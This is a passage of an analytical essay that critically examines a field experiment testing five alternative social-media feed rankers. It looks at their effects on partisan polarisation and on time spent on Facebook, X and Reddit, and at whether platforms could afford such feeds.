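Across all five rankers, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The index combines the thermometer gap with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The p-value is about 0.02, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005.

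The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so 1.5 points amounts to two and a half years of growth. That comparison indicates the size of the change but doesn't mean it would last that long.

About half of the fall in the index came from cooler feelings towards people's own party. Feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 standard deviations and feelings towards one's own worsened by 0.028, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Someone who wants less blind loyalty might welcome both. But if a platform advertised a 1.5-point reduction in polarisation, most people would think Democrats and Republicans had warmed to each other by 1.5 points, when the increase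 was probably about half that.

This also affects comparisons with other experiments, which don't all report the same thing.

| Experiment | Thermometer measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Gap between the parties | 0.96 points narrower |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 2.11 points warmer |
| Stray and colleagues, all rankers | Gap between the parties | 1.5 points narrower |

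Stray and colleagues consider these figures similar enough to suggest that the results can be replicated. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern as the index, however, their participants warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 points, a third of the change on X. Piccardi and colleagues had asked people to use X every day and only on the web, so their extension controlled nearly everything participants saw there. Stray and colleagues couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

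All of these effects are smaller than those of one-off exercises such as conversations and quizzes. Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood reviewed attempts to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 points, but raised doubts about how long the effects last and whether such attempts can reach many people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to every user and leave it running.

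The experiment found no significant change in empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. With only two questions on empathy, the survey could easily have missed a small change, and it would be odd for feelings about the other party to improve without one.

### Results for each ranker

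The table gives each ranker's effect on polarisation, on how people rated their experience of the platforms (both in standard deviations) and on daily minutes of use. Results in bold are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
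| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" significantly reduced polarisation, though the estimated effect was a reduction for all five rankers. The experiment was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another, as the organisers acknowledge in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. "Diverse Approval", the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about half a minute a day. It relied on a language model's guesses about what the two parties would approve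 of, which the researchers had not systematically checked, so the result doesn't show how ranking by real approval would perform.

People reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, and some of the political news in autumn 2024 was negative. The organisers also say they had no real opportunity to test the rankers on users and improve them first, as a platform normally would.

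"Add News" reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse, without improving their knowledge of the news. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation by about the same amount with no clear effect on experience. Based on these results, it would be the safer choice for a platform, although it cut time on Facebook and Reddit.

### Time on Facebook, Reddit and X

The headline figures, presented as covering all rankers, are a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 0.2 minutes on Reddit and a rise of 0.32 minutes on X. They seem to describe only the two Jigsaw rankers. When Stray and colleagues analysed those two separately, they got the same results to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five rankers would be −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

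The statistical model probably explains the match. It compares people on the same date who enrolled at the same time and are equally far into the treatment. The control group's nominal starting date is the same as that of the earliest rankers, so the three later rankers would have had no control users for comparison. The polarisation estimate comes from a different model and appears to cover all five. The headline therefore pairs a fall in polarisation under five rankers with a change in use under only two of them, and leaves out the large drop on X under Diverse Approval.

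The changes are small in minutes but not trivial as percentages, because participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. In the headline results, time spent fell by 6 or 7 per cent on Facebook and about 11 per cent on Reddit, and rose by about 11 per cent on X.

On Facebook and X, likes, shares and similar actions moved in much the same direction as time spent. Under the two Jigsaw rankers, people took about 6 per cent fewer of these actions on Facebook and about 20 per cent more on X. Challenging Stereotypes raised the number on X by nearly 40 per cent, while Diverse Approval cut it by about a quarter. On Reddit, however, Challenging Stereotypes seemed to reduce the time people spent but clearly increased the number of actions they took.

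Nobody knows why the platforms differed. X's usual ranking may not have been very good at holding the attention of people who used it on a computer, so a cruder method could improve on it. X would then have been off the Pareto frontier, meaning that it could gain on one aim without losing on the other. Facebook may have been closer to the frontier, in which case any change to its ranking would tend to reduce use.

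The increase on X also seems to conflict with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which people with less hostile feeds spent less time there. But Piccardi and colleagues only moved hostile political posts far down the feed, while Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also promoted constructive posts and comments and ran for months. People may use X less when software only demotes hostile posts, but more when it also shows them something better to read.

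### Whether platforms can afford a less polarising feed

Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms, because the effects on engagement were small and sometimes positive. Their results show that reducing polarisation does not always reduce engagement, though a particular company could still lose some.

Both rankers that significantly reduced polarisation cut the time users spent on Facebook by about 7 per cent. Facebook, Reddit and X belong to different companies, so extra time on X doesn't make up for Meta's loss on Facebook. A company that sells advertising probably wouldn't consider such a loss negligible, though it might accept it in return for a large social benefit or to avoid regulation.

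X looks more promising, since the ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic raised use there by about 16 per cent. But each participant's ranker changed all three feeds at once, so the fall in polarisation could have come mainly from Facebook or Reddit. To establish that changing X's feed can both reduce polarisation and raise use, researchers would need to change only that feed.

Pooling the five rankers creates a similar problem, because no platform can introduce their average. The researchers had planned the pooling in advance, and it makes small effects easier to detect. The rankers "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had no significant effect on total time across the three platforms, but their confidence intervals allow for a loss of about 4 per cent or a gain of about 3 per cent.

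The extension recorded time only on computers. Someone who found Facebook less interesting on a laptop might have opened it on a phone instead, where the feed was unchanged. The total loss of time on Facebook would then be smaller than the recorded loss. If the same ranking also applied to phones, however, both the reduction in polarisation and the loss of time could be larger. The organisers expect the larger reduction if a platform adopts their methods on every device, but they can't assume that engagement would stay the same.

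The participants weren't typical users either. The researchers recruited them from a pool of more than 250,000 people, and 62 per cent of the final sample were Democrats or leaned that way. In the main analysis, total time fell mostly among participants who weren't Democrats. They spent 0.69 minutes a day less on the three platforms, while Democrats' use hardly changed. The difference between the groups wasn't significant at the 5 per cent level, but if it is real, a platform with more Republicans would lose more time.

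Only 53 per cent of the sample completed either follow-up survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. People with new rankers were no more likely to drop out than the control group, and the results were similar when the researchers changed how long people had to keep the extension to be included. This makes it less likely that drop-out created the effect, but people who left because they were tired of politics might have reacted differently from those who stayed.

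Time spent on a platform is also an imperfect measure of its income. The extension left adverts in their original positions, but Stray and colleagues did not report how many people saw or clicked on them. A minute of shopping posts may earn more than a minute of political argument, and advertisers may pay more to appear beside pleasant posts. If so, income could fall by less than time spent. It could also fall by more, and the drop in adverts seen when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts is a reason for caution.

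None of these experiments could observe how creators would adapt. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. A senator has no reason to write differently because a few thousand people have installed an extension, when nearly all her followers still have the ordinary feed. If the whole platform changed, she might attack her opponents less, which could reduce polarisation further. She might also post less often, or move to a rival platform and take her audience with her.

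Members of the team are developing similar feeds for Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If enough people choose these feeds, creators there could eventually have a reason to write for the new rankings. But people who choose a less hostile feed probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reliably measure the effect on polarisation or engagement. To measure it reliably, Bluesky or another platform would have to assign the feeds at random, preferably to whole communities so that creators and their audiences experienced the change together.
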